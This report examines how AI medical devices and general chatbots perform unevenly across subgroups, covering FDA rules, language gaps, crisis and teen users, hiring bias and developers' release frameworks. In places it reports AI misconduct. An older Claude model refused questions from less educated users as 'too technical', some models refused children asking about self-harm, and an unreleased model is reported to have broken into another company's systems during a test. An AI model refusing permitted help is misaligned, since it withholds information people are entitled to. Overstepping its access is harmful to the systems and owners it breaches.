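In a hypothetical example, 100 people with dark skin have the disease. Device A rejects 30 of their photos and detects 63 of the remaining 70 cases, or 90%. Device B rejects five and detects 76 of the remaining 95, or 80%. Device A would rank higher if the release decision used only detection rates among accepted photos, though B finds 13 more people with the disease. Whether A is more dangerous depends on what happens to the 30 people whose photos it rejects. The harm may be small if they see a doctor, but it's greater if they take the rejection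 as reassurance.

The draft recommends analysing the discarded cases to check that they aren't simply the hard ones. A release gate should also count the discarded cases by subgroup.

### Four answers to a weak result

**A narrower intended use.** The manufacturer of the X-ray device could limit the device's intended use to fixed scanners. The FDA's draft says that poor performance in a subgroup can affect the scope of the intended use, and the agency has often set such limits. When it authorised the autonomous eye-screening system IDx-DR in 2018, it said the system shouldn't be used during pregnancy, when diabetic eye disease can progress very quickly. It also excluded patients with symptoms such as persistent vision loss.

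Restricting a device's label works well when staff can easily recognise the excluded cases and send them elsewhere, but badly when the excluded group has nowhere else to go or the boundary is a trait such as race. A device labelled only for light skin, for example, would avoid errors on dark skin by denying people with dark skin a useful test. Doctors may also legally use a device outside its label, so the restriction may not prevent its use on the excluded group.

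**A warning or published limitation** on the label can give the detection rate for mobile scanners and advise radiologists not to rely on a negative result. The FDA's draft recommends that labels report performance by subgroup, with confidence intervals for all estimates. If a hospital can adjust the cut-off, the label should give subgroup results at each setting, because the gap between subgroups may be small at one cut-off and large at another.

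A warning helps only if someone can act on it. A radiologist can re-examine an image, but a patient using a device at home may have no other source of advice. The draft says that disclosing a significant risk to a subpopulation "alone may not be an adequate risk control", which implies that some performance gaps are too dangerous to address with a warning label alone.

In January 2024 the FDA authorised DermaSensor, a handheld device that uses light to assess skin lesions. In the main trial the device flagged 214 of 224 skin cancers (95.5%) but cleared only about a fifth of the harmless lesions. The FDA limited its use to patients aged 40 and over, to lesions that a doctor already found suspicious, and to doctors who aren't dermatologists. It also required more testing after sale in groups representative of the US population, including groups that had contributed few melanomas to the earlier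 trials.

Allowing the sale first was practical because melanoma is more than 20 times as common in White Americans as in Black Americans, so collecting enough cases from Black patients could take years. But during those years, doctors use the device on Black patients with little evidence of how well it works for them. A requirement to do the study after sales begin needs a deadline, a minimum number of cases and a stated consequence for a bad result, or the study can remain unfinished while sales continue.

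The evidence on IDx-DR was also more limited for individual racial groups than for its headline result. Its trial had 198 patients with the disease, and about 29% of all participants were Black. If the disease was equally common in every group, about 57 of those 198 patients were Black, and the margin of error on their detection rate would be about 9 percentage points either way.

A predetermined change control plan, which the FDA approves in advance, describes the changes a manufacturer intends to make, how it will test them, and which results would allow it to release them without another FDA submission. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA accepted the first such plans as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorised them.

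For the X-ray device, the plan could cover retraining on more images from mobile scanners. The manufacturer could release the update if the confidence interval for the detection rate on mobile scanners was entirely above 85% and the detection rate on fixed scanners had fallen by less than one percentage point. If the retrained model's true detection rate on mobile scanners was 93%, the manufacturer would need about 130 new cases for an 80% chance of meeting the first condition. The second condition would need far more data, but it stops the manufacturer from improving results for one group by worsening them for another.

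This plan is the most attractive of the four answers because it lets the manufacturer quickly repair a known weakness. But US law allows such a plan only if the device is safe and effective without the planned changes, and the plan permits an update but doesn't require it. A reviewer who considers 75% unacceptable for mobile scanners must therefore still restrict or refuse the first version.

### Monitoring and failures after sale

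A device that passes every subgroup test may still get worse later, as hospitals buy new scanners and the mix of patients changes. The overall error rate is a poor way to detect this, as the triage model from earlier sections shows. If its miss rate in group B rose from 11% to 15%, the overall rate would rise only from 2.0% to 2.4%, still under the 3% limit. If group B instead grew from 10% to 30% of emergencies, the overall rate would double to 4%, even though the model was no worse for either group. Someone who saw only the overall rate would miss the first change and might respond to the second by looking for a fault in the model.

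The FDA's power to require monitoring depends on how a device reaches the market. If a device is cleared as equivalent to an older one, the agency generally does not require a monitoring plan unless its rules for that type of device already include one. It can write such a rule when it authorises a new type of device through De Novo, and it can make monitoring a condition of approval for a class III device. The De Novo decision is a good time to require subgroup monitoring because the rule will also apply to later competitors.

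How to monitor is less settled. Yoo and Bailey's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* describes a 2025 consultation in which the agency asked which measures manufacturers use and what should trigger a closer look. Monitoring can't detect a growing gap between subgroups, however often it is done, unless it records each patient's subgroup and true diagnosis.

Independent researchers have found uneven error rates in products already on sale. Nguyen and colleagues (2024) ran an FDA-cleared mammography tool on scans from 4,855 women who did not have cancer, with roughly equal numbers of White, Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. The odds of a false alarm were 1.5 times as high for Black women as for White women, and 0.7 times as high for Asian women. Women in their seventies also had more false alarms than women in their fifties. The scans all came from one institution,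 and because none showed cancer, the study couldn't test whether the tool also missed more cancers in some groups. The results show that a buyer could have had a subgroup problem without knowing it, but not that performance had fallen since the FDA's review.

### How often subgroup results are public

Buyers usually can't check for themselves whether a device makes more errors in some groups than in others. Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) read the FDA's public summaries for 692 AI devices authorised between 1995 and 2023. Only 3.6% of the summaries, or about 25, included the race or ethnicity of the people in the study, and about 18% included their ages. Reporting results by group requires more than this, because someone must also count each group's errors separately.

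Windecker and colleagues (2025) looked at 903 devices and found reports of clinical performance studies for 505 of them. Of these, 145 (29%) had data by sex and 117 (23%) addressed age groups, or 16% and 13% of all 903 devices.

As with the oximeter summaries, a manufacturer may have given the FDA more evidence than the public can see. Some software, such as a tool that sharpens images, may need less clinical evidence, and the older devices predate much of the current concern about bias. The FDA's draft includes a sample public summary with a "model card", a short standard description of a model and its performance. If manufacturers adopted it and included subgroup results, hospitals could compare products with little extra work, because the analysis would already exist.

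### Rules in the EU, the UK and Canada

Other regulators ask for similar evidence and also leave the acceptable gap between groups to judgement. In the EU, most diagnostic software needs a certificate from a notified body, a private organisation that a government has approved to assess devices. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also requires data for high-risk systems to be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the systems will be used. Where appropriate, the instructions must state how the system performs for specific groups. These duties were originally due to apply to medical devices from August 2027.

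The UK applies its general device rules to AI, and Great Britain has had stricter requirements for monitoring after sale since June 2025. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that US and UK officials discussed rules better suited to generative AI during an industry conference in October 2026. Health Canada's 2025 guidance on machine learning devices asks manufacturers to consider sex, gender and other identity factors throughout a device's life. Like the FDA, Health Canada accepts plans for future updates.

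### Generative AI and open-ended output

This kind of review works best for a device with a limited task. The X-ray device receives one kind of image and gives one of two answers, so testers can count its errors in a table. A medical chatbot's errors are harder to count because it may receive any question in any wording and may answer the same question differently the next day.

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI-enabled medical devices, described on its page *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper requests comments and does not commit the agency to any policy. The central difficulty, as quoted in Eglovitch (2026), *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, is that for these devices "the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large" for the usual method, testing a representative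 sample of them, to be practical.

The FDA is considering an approach modelled loosely on how doctors qualify. Examiners sample a medical student's knowledge and judgement, since they can't test every possible case, and others then watch the new doctor at work. Testers would similarly run a generative device on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and then check it under realistic conditions. That check could use old patient records, a trial run whose outputs don't affect care, or a full clinical study. Testers would assess the finished product, including its instructions and safeguards, because a foundation model (the general-purpose model underneath) can behave differently in different products.

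Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists ten elements that the benchmarks could cover. One is subgroup performance across demographics, dialects, accents and levels of literacy. Including dialect, accent and literacy is important, given how much worse models did on real patients' messages and on Hindi in Latin letters. Another element is whether answers stay the same when a question is repeated or reworded. Testers could usefully measure this consistency for each subgroup, since a model might answer consistently when questions are in formal English but not when they are in dialect.

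Open-ended output also makes it harder to define an error. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says that for tools which decide how urgently someone needs care, the FDA sees possible danger in both overstating and understating the urgency, so a limit on missed emergencies alone would not be enough. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, reports that answers with no single correct version could be compared with those of a panel of clinicians or with typical performance in practice. The FDA also asks whether testers should sometimes compare the device with the care people would get without it. That would set the lowest standard for people with the worst care, as with the nurse in the triage example.

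Graders can introduce a disparity of their own. Clinicians, or a language model acting as the judge, may mark good answers as wrong or overlook bad ones if they interpret one dialect less accurately. Some of each group's conversations should therefore go to graders who know how that group writes.

The discussion paper's biggest gap is that it sets no pass mark. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, objects that it doesn't explain how a manufacturer should set acceptance criteria for a product with varied outputs, and argues that this question should be settled before how to test. Covington similarly points out that the FDA proposes to rank risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could cause, but doesn't say how much evidence each level of risk would require. The paper does name subgroup performance as something to test, which is progress, but without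 a pass mark a reviewer is in the same position as with the X-ray device.

A device's results can also change after it has passed, for reasons outside the manufacturer's control. The company that supplies the foundation model may update it, which could improve the average while making answers worse for one group. The FDA asks how manufacturers should detect such changes. It also suggests that foundation model developers could voluntarily give it confidential information, which according to Innolitics could include subgroup benchmark results. This information would help reviewers, but it wouldn't replace rerunning the finished device's subgroup tests after each update.

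RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments. The agency plans to draft guidance on generative AI during fiscal 2027, though Covington warns that formal policy could be years away. Sources disagree on whether devices that use generative AI are already on sale. MedTech Dive says that none on the market uses it in a regulated way, while Innolitics points to UpDoc, cleared in December 2025, in which a language model handles the conversation, backed by a fixed protocol.

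The proposal with the largest consequences for small groups is to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get AI devices cleared, strongly supports this. It argues that studies before sale can bankrupt a company and still cover only one version of a product, whereas monitoring finds failures that nobody predicted. Lenz notes that the FDA has offered a similar trade before but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

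Innolitics's argument is a good one for common failures, but monitoring may take a long time to find rare failures in small groups. Suppose clinicians review a random 500 messages a month from the triage model's users. If 8% describe emergencies and a tenth of those come from group B, the reviewers will see four group B emergencies a month. If the device misses 11% of group B's emergencies, they will find a missed one about every two months. They would need 21 months to collect the 85 cases required to compare the two groups reliably, and the device would keep missing group B's emergencies at the same rate in the meantime.

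Reviewing more messages from group B would shorten the wait, but the manufacturer would have to know which users belong to it. A regulator could also limit the number of users until monitoring had produced enough cases from each group. That would still allow learning from real use while exposing fewer people to a failure that the tests before sale were too small to find.

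## Where frontier models fail some users more than others

Many people ask general-purpose chatbots about their health, although these chatbots reach the public without a medical device review. Most of what we know about which users they fail comes from researchers who send them test messages and compare the answers.

A model may give one person a worse answer than another because of the language of the message, what the message reveals about its writer, or whom it describes. Studies often confuse these causes. If a nurse asks in English about a Zulu-speaking patient, the model's bias about such patients can affect the answer, but its weakness in Zulu can't. The distinction matters for a release gate because testers can see which language a message is in and whom it describes, but they rarely know who wrote it.

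### Language and dialect

*HealMed* (2026) introduces a test of 1,000 medical questions in each of nine languages, built with help from 23 physicians and other experts. It compares 14 models' accuracy on the questions with fixed answers in Thai, Swahili and Zulu, which have less digital text, with their accuracy in English, German, Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese and Chinese. The gap was only 1.9 to 5.5 percentage points for the five proprietary models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, and larger for all the others. Two open models with almost the same overall accuracy, 65%, had gaps of 10 and 27 points, so a release threshold based on average accuracy couldn't have distinguished between them.

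Averaging over several languages also hides large differences between them. Across the 14 models, accuracy was about 6 points lower in Thai than in English, with similar gaps for Japanese and Chinese, but 15 points lower in Swahili and 29 points lower in Zulu.

Ten of the models also wrote free answers, which an automated judge scored from 1 to 5. It gave scores below 3 to 10% of answers in English, 47% in Swahili and 60% in Zulu, mostly because of wrong terminology and poor grammar. It also rated 17% of the Swahili answers and 23% of the Zulu ones as medically unsafe or nearly so. GPT-5.4, however, scored about the same in the three lower-resource languages, taken together, as in the other six.

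Needless refusals were rare but uneven. The older GPT-4o refused 2% of the Zulu questions (eight of 400) and none of the English ones, while GPT-5.4 refused none in either language. Safeguards against harmful requests can also work less well in some languages, so a developer can't assume that a safety result in English holds in others.

Some gaps have nearly closed. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) compared four leading models of 2025 on 433 engineering questions in Persian and English. Grok 4 scored 2.5 points higher in English, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.2 points higher in Persian. But multiple-choice exams may understate the gaps, because they score only the final choice and can miss differences in reasoning. *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (2026) found that models reasoned less well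 about diagnoses in French than in English, although French is well represented in training data.

Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, had more than 50 models translate English text into other languages and back. Translation quality closely followed each language's share of the text on the web and was much worse for languages with little text, but the gap has been shrinking with successive model releases. The test leaves out languages without one settled written standard, such as Kurdish, so it can't show whether translation has improved for their speakers too.

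Evidence on dialects is more limited, and much of it comes from small models. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) tested models such as GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-2B on questions rewritten in African American and Singaporean English. On questions the models had answered correctly in standard English, accuracy fell by 5 to 16 points in one set and 7 to 20 in another. These figures overstate the effect of dialect, because any rewording changes some answers, and when all the original answers were correct, every change counts as a loss. The drops across all questions were smaller.

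### What a message reveals about its writer

The clearest experiment on users' education, *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024), tested three models that are now old: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the small Llama 3-8B. Each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions followed a short biography of the user. On questions about common misconceptions, all three models were less accurate when the biography described someone with little education or weak English, and accuracy dropped most for users with both. On science questions, GPT-4's drop for less educated users was not statistically significant.

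Claude also refused to answer almost 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% of questions with no user biography, whereas GPT-4 refused almost nobody. In some refusals, Claude said the subject seemed too technical for someone with the user's background. Claude answered the same questions correctly for other users, so it was withholding information it could have given.

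Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment on current models, so we don't know whether they still do this. Newer studies have looked at writing style instead. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) found that models inferred users' identities from their style alone and changed their answers about medicine, law, government benefits and salaries. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) retold whole medical cases in the voices of different patients, without stating their race or income. Models were less accurate on these retellings than on the clinical versions, which fits the drop that Basu and colleagues found with real patients' messages.

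If a model does badly on an informal message, the cause is hard to identify. The model may have misunderstood the words, or it may have understood them and given a simpler or more guarded answer because of what the style suggested about the writer. More training on informal text would help with the first problem but not necessarily the second. A tester could distinguish the two by adding to the same message that the writer is a doctor. If the answer improves, the model had understood the words well enough to give a better one.

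### The patient described in the prompt

Researchers usually study bias about patients by keeping a medical case fixed and changing only the patient's described identity. The largest such audit, by Omar and colleagues (2025), gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases in 32 demographic variations and collected 1.7 million outputs, according to *EQUITRIAGE* (2026). *Dr. Bias* (2025) reports that these models more often rated cases as urgent and recommended a mental health assessment when the patient was described as Black and homeless or Black and transgender.

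Comparing two answers shows whether they differ but not which is right, so it can't establish an error rate. A count of changed answers also doesn't distinguish missed emergencies from false alarms. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) therefore counts cases rated too low in urgency separately from those rated too high.

Researchers have tested old and new models for bias in pain treatment on largely the same cases. Q-Pain, an earlier project, found that GPT-2 and GPT-3 treated patients differently by race and gender. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, gave 50 of its cases and six new ones to 17 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each patient appeared as both a man and a woman of each of four races, and the prompt either stated the patient's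 race and sex or only implied them with a name.

None of the 1,386 comparisons in this experiment was significant after correction for the number of tests. The models' pain ratings were also equivalent across groups to within one point on a 0-to-10 scale, which is better evidence than a lack of significance. The opioid results were less certain. A smaller experiment with four open models couldn't rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points in how often patients got a strong opioid.

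The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. Depending on the model and its settings, the same White man got the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses.

Young and Matthews also measured how often a model changed its answer when nothing about the patient had changed, which they call the noise floor. They cite a study in which this happened in 2.5% to 23.7% of repeated runs, depending on the model. In their own earlier audit, swapping the patient's gender changed 9.9% to 43.8% of triage decisions in five proprietary models. The two studies used different tasks, but noise could explain most of a rate near 10% and probably not most of a rate of 43.8%.

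*Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) found that three new models, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash, all changed the urgency they assigned to identical symptoms when the prompt stated the patient's socioeconomic status. Only Gemini Flash reliably reacted to a ZIP code alone. The models' explanations rarely mentioned status, and telling them not to be biased didn't remove the effect.

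The paper calls this effect protective and attributes it to assumptions about access to care. These assumptions can be reasonable, since someone without a regular doctor may need an emergency room more, but they may be wrong about an individual patient. Other changes are harder to defend. Young and Matthews describe an audit that compared models' decisions with what later happened to the patients. The audit found harmful changes in priority when the prompt mentioned homelessness, substance use or a psychiatric history, but not when it mentioned race, language or insurance.

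### People in crisis

People in a mental health crisis are a very small share of a chatbot's users, but there are many of them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week 0.15% of users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.01% contain possible signs of psychosis or mania.

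The Decoder calculated that these shares came to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people, based on the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time. By September 2026, OpenAI claimed more than a billion weekly users. If the shares haven't changed, the figures are now at least 1.5 million and 700,000, with some people in both groups.

A chatbot that failed every user who showed signs of suicidal intent, and nobody else, would have an average failure rate of only 0.15%. If it failed 1% of those users, it would fail 15,000 people a week.

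The estimates are rough because something so rare is hard to count. If a detector caught 90% of the users with signs of suicidal intent and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of everyone else, about four in ten of its flags would be false alarms. The 0.15% also leaves out people who are in danger but give no explicit sign.

Newer models do better on the developers' own tests. In late 2025, Anthropic published the share of appropriate responses to messages about suicide and self-harm from two generations of its largest model:

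| Test | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One message with a clear risk | 97.2% | 98.6% |
| A conversation of several turns | 56% | 86% |
| Taking over a real conversation from an older model | 36% | 91% |

Anthropic also measured how often the models refused harmless requests on these topics, such as questions about research on suicide prevention. Opus 4.1 refused none and Opus 4.5 refused 0.075%, so the improvement in safety came with very few extra refusals.

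Opus 4.5 failed 1.4% of the single messages and 14% of the conversations, although the two tests also used different scenarios and standards. A release gate that tested only single messages would have made the model look far safer than it was in longer conversations.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports further progress with long conversations. Safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm where the risk became clear only gradually. But OpenAI doesn't give the rates before and after, so outsiders can't tell how many failures remain.

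### Minors

For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), testers sent ChatGPT the same 390 mental health prompts before and after OpenAI introduced a teen mode in August 2026. They used accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Child psychiatrists had decided beforehand that 201 of the prompts called for a crisis resource. The table shows how often ChatGPT named a crisis hotline in reply to those 201 prompts.

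| Topic | Before teen mode | After |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 88% | 77% |
| Psychosis | 64% | 32% |
| Depression | 63% | 3% |
| Mood | 44% | 0% |
| Mania | 25% | 0% |
| Substance use | 4% | 58% |
| Eating disorders | 0% | 0% |
| All 201 prompts | 33% | 23% |

Despite the drop, ChatGPT encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult more often, in 94% of replies, up from 87%. It named a hotline, a health professional or some other medical resource in 74%, down from 77%, a change of about six prompts that could be due to chance. Still, about one reply in four gave no such resource when the psychiatrists thought it should. The institute requires a 95% pass rate for the most severe harms, and ChatGPT fell short on three of the five.

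ChatGPT also gave a resource in 27 of 30 replies about ADHD where none was needed. This count can include a suggestion to see a doctor, which would do little harm. The institute worries that teenagers who keep seeing unneeded referrals will stop reading them.

The before-and-after comparison doesn't isolate the effect of teen mode, because OpenAI may have changed the underlying model in the same weeks. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI also disputed the findings. One dispute concerns alerts to parents, which never arrived in the institute's test of more than a dozen new accounts. OpenAI said that alerts work only after a parent's account has been linked to the teenager's for about three hours. Some of the test accounts had been linked longer than that, and some hadn't.

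A chatbot can adapt to a child only if it has some sign of the user's age. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) compared children's questions that gave no clue to age, implied it or stated it. When questions gave no clue, 25% of responses refused to help and gave no useful guidance, as did 84% of responses about self-harm. Refusing is a failure there because it leaves a child in danger without help. Models did better when the question implied the user's age, and better still when it stated it. But implying the age also raised the share of responses with factual errors from 3.4% to 7.6%.

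A product's protections for minors may not turn on even when a user states their age. The institute's testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds, then wrote about middle school and said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in its replies, but after about 1,000 prompts over seven days it had not switched any of the accounts to teen mode.

The two studies are evidence of high failure rates for minors, but they don't measure how much worse minors fare than other users, because neither compared teenagers with adults on the same prompts.

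### Job applicants

In hiring, the racial gap changed direction before it narrowed. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models real job postings and pairs of invented candidates who were identical except that one had a name typical of Black Americans and the other a name typical of White Americans. Each model judged 24,024 pairs, deciding yes or no on a phone interview for each candidate.

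GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, accepted candidates with White names 2.1 percentage points more often than those with Black names. Gao and colleagues based their design on a field experiment at 108 large companies, where the gap among human employers was 1.6 points. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3 points, and four showed no significant difference. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.9 points, while most later models favoured women, by as much as 5.8 points for Claude 3 Haiku, from 2024. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap by race or gender.

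One model from 2023 is weak evidence about that whole generation, but the result shows why a gate should test for gaps in both directions. A 3-point gap would break the four-fifths rule only if the model accepted fewer than 15% of the favoured group, but it would still change many decisions in a tool that screens millions of people.

Tests with candidates who are identical except for their names measure only how a name affects a model's output. They can't detect the kind of adverse impact that Bommasani and colleagues found in a deployed screener, which assessed applicants using game results that differed from person to person.

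The format of the question can also affect the result. Employers often rank applicants instead of judging them one at a time. Young and Matthews describe Vohra and Ravikiran's preregistered study of hiring, lending and medical triage, in which applications differed only by name. None of the 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction, and whether the model rated or ranked the applications mattered about as much as the names did.

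### Why test results may not match real use

Some tests give the model a user's biography, which real users rarely do, though a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations may have similar information. Poole-Dayan and colleagues had a language model write many of the biographies in their study, and warn that these may be caricatures that exaggerate the results. Invented dialect has the same problem. Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, compared text from three models with the speech and tweets of people who use the dialect, and found that the models reproduced stereotypes. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) uses 100 extracts from recorded conversations instead, but notes that most tests still rely on synthetic or stylised text.

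Different clues to the same identity can also give different results. Young and Matthews cite a study of 14.8 million prompts in which the size and even the direction of a bias depended on which clue the researchers chose. A release test that uses one name or phrase for each group may therefore measure how a model responds to that name or phrase more than how it responds to the group.

A low score in Swahili may reflect badly translated test questions as well as a weak model. When experts corrected the machine translations in *HealMed*, scores on individual sets of questions moved up or down by an average of 4 to 6 points in Thai, Swahili and Zulu. That is about as large as the language gap for the best models. Even a perfect translation leaves out the spelling mistakes and mixed scripts of real messages, like the Hindi in Latin letters that Khullar and colleagues studied.

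Automated graders, or programs that judge text, can misread some dialects more often than others. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) tested programs that detect emotions in tweets. One program's false positive rate was 25% for tweets with few features of African American English and 60% for tweets with many. GPT-4o-mini was at least 3.5 times as likely to miss joy in African American English as in general American English.

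A grader like this can show a gap between groups that doesn't exist. Suppose a model gives bad answers to 10% of messages from each of two groups, and the grader catches them all. If it also rejects 5% of the good answers to group A and 15% of those to group B, the measured error rates will be 14.5% and 23.5%. The grader can also hide a real gap. If the true error rates are 5% and 15%, and the grader rejects no good answers but catches 90% of the bad answers to group A and only 30% of those to group B, both measured rates will be 4.5%.

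The clinicians who judged sensitive conversations for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so a measured failure rate of 5% or 10% on such conversations depends partly on who graded them. Checking whether a reply named a hotline is more reliable, but it measures less of what makes a reply good.

OpenAI picks test conversations that are likely to go wrong, so its published failure rates are higher than those in ordinary use. Anthropic ran its tests without the standing instructions its chatbot normally receives and without the banner that directs users at risk to a helpline, so people using the finished product may get more help than the scores suggest.

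Progress on a hard test may not carry over fully to real use either. An update to GPT-5 cut the failure rate on OpenAI's test for psychosis and mania from 73% to 8%, a fall of 89%, but OpenAI estimated that it reduced failures in real conversations by 65%. For suicide and self-harm, the test failure rate fell from 23% to 9%, or by 61%, close to the 65% OpenAI estimated for real conversations.

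## What frontier developers' release rules require for subgroups

OpenAI and Anthropic publish failure rates for some vulnerable users, but neither has said what rate would stop a release. The frameworks under which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind can withhold a model cover catastrophes such as biological attacks. None sets a maximum error rate for a subgroup.

### What can block a release

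Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, names four developments that call for stronger safeguards. A model might help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, or replace the rare experts needed to design new ones. It might be in a position to sabotage systems that people rely on. Or it might automate the work of large research teams. One numerical sign of the last development is a doubling of the pace of AI progress that automation plausibly explains.

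Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, a safety officer, usually make the final decision on the risk assessment and the model's release. If the company's case depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models create similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors, must also approve the assessment.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Since February 2026, the company has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months, explaining whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. Adding up benefits and risks across the whole world can hide harm to a small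 group, just as an average error rate can.

Anthropic says the policy isn't meant to cover every kind of harm, and that its usage policy and research on societal effects address others. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) has more than 60 pages on whether its models might work against the people who use them.

OpenAI has two overlapping frameworks. OpenAI (2026) calls the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the EU. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. OpenAI does not deploy a model if the risk remaining after safeguards is above acceptable levels. Harmful manipulation has no capability tiers yet, and so no limit that a model must meet before release,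 because OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may deal with it better than testing beforehand.

In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the framework dated from 2023, and that an unreleased model had broken into another company's systems during a test. The framework's thresholds affect releases. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concluded that its Astra model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. Astra was therefore the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and it needed stronger safeguards.

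OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, covers models from training to public release. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to staff use, and another before public release. An internal Safety Advisory Group may examine these decisions, a board committee oversees them, and OpenAI can withhold a release if the evidence isn't good enough.

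The risks covered are still misuse and models that act against their developers' intentions. After a release, OpenAI's investigators look for users planning cyberattacks or biological attacks, for people copying the model, and for misbehaviour by the model itself. These searches would be unlikely to reveal that a chatbot gave worse medical advice in Zulu.

The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, similarly describes "critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research and models that could undermine human control. When a model reaches one, a corporate governance body has to accept a written safety argument before general release.

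| Developer | Risks covered | Who decides | Limit for a subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by models, automated research | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | None |
| OpenAI | Cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation, loss of control | Company leadership, with advice from an internal safety group and oversight by a board committee | None |
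| Google DeepMind | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated research, loss of control | Corporate governance bodies | None |

### Why scattered harms don't count

OpenAI's governance framework defines severe harm to include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Version X of the triage model misses 1,100 of group B's 10,000 emergencies. If one in 20 missed emergencies leads to a death (an invented figure), 55 people in group B die. An AI-assisted attack that killed 55 people would pass the 50-death threshold, but these deaths would not because they occur in separate incidents.

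Developers have good reason to set stricter release rules for catastrophic risks than for errors that fall mainly on one group, because they can repair a model that serves a group badly but nobody can undo an engineered pandemic. That difference doesn't justify having no limit on subgroup errors, since a repair comes too late for the people whose emergencies the model has already missed.

For catastrophic risks, developers also accept more of the burden of proof. OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and says structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and feedback) continues. A release gate could similarly treat group B's miss rate as too high unless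 the developer can rule that out.

A subgroup limit would in some ways be easier to apply than the existing thresholds, because testers can count missed emergencies and the developer can set the acceptable number before anyone sees the results. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thinks most of Anthropic's threshold decisions are good but objects that the company gathers a lot of data and then decides by feel. He asks what result in the biological tests would have crossed the threshold. That is hard to say in advance, because it's unclear what counts as replacing a rare expert.

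### What system cards report by group

Developers publish a system card, a description of a model and its test results, with most major releases. Some of the results concern particular groups of users, or topics that matter mostly to one group. These are examples from the past 16 months:

| Topic | Model | Result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | GPT-5 (August 2025) | Exam questions answered correctly: 91% in Spanish, 88% in Swahili, 81% in Yoruba | An older OpenAI model |
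| Child safety | Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | Comparable | Claude Opus 5 |
| Mental health | Claude Opus 5.5 | Comparable | Claude Opus 5 |
| Election integrity | Claude Opus 5.5 | Slightly lower, within the margin of error | Claude Opus 5 |
| Political balance | Claude Opus 5.5 | Slightly more even-handed | Claude Opus 5 |

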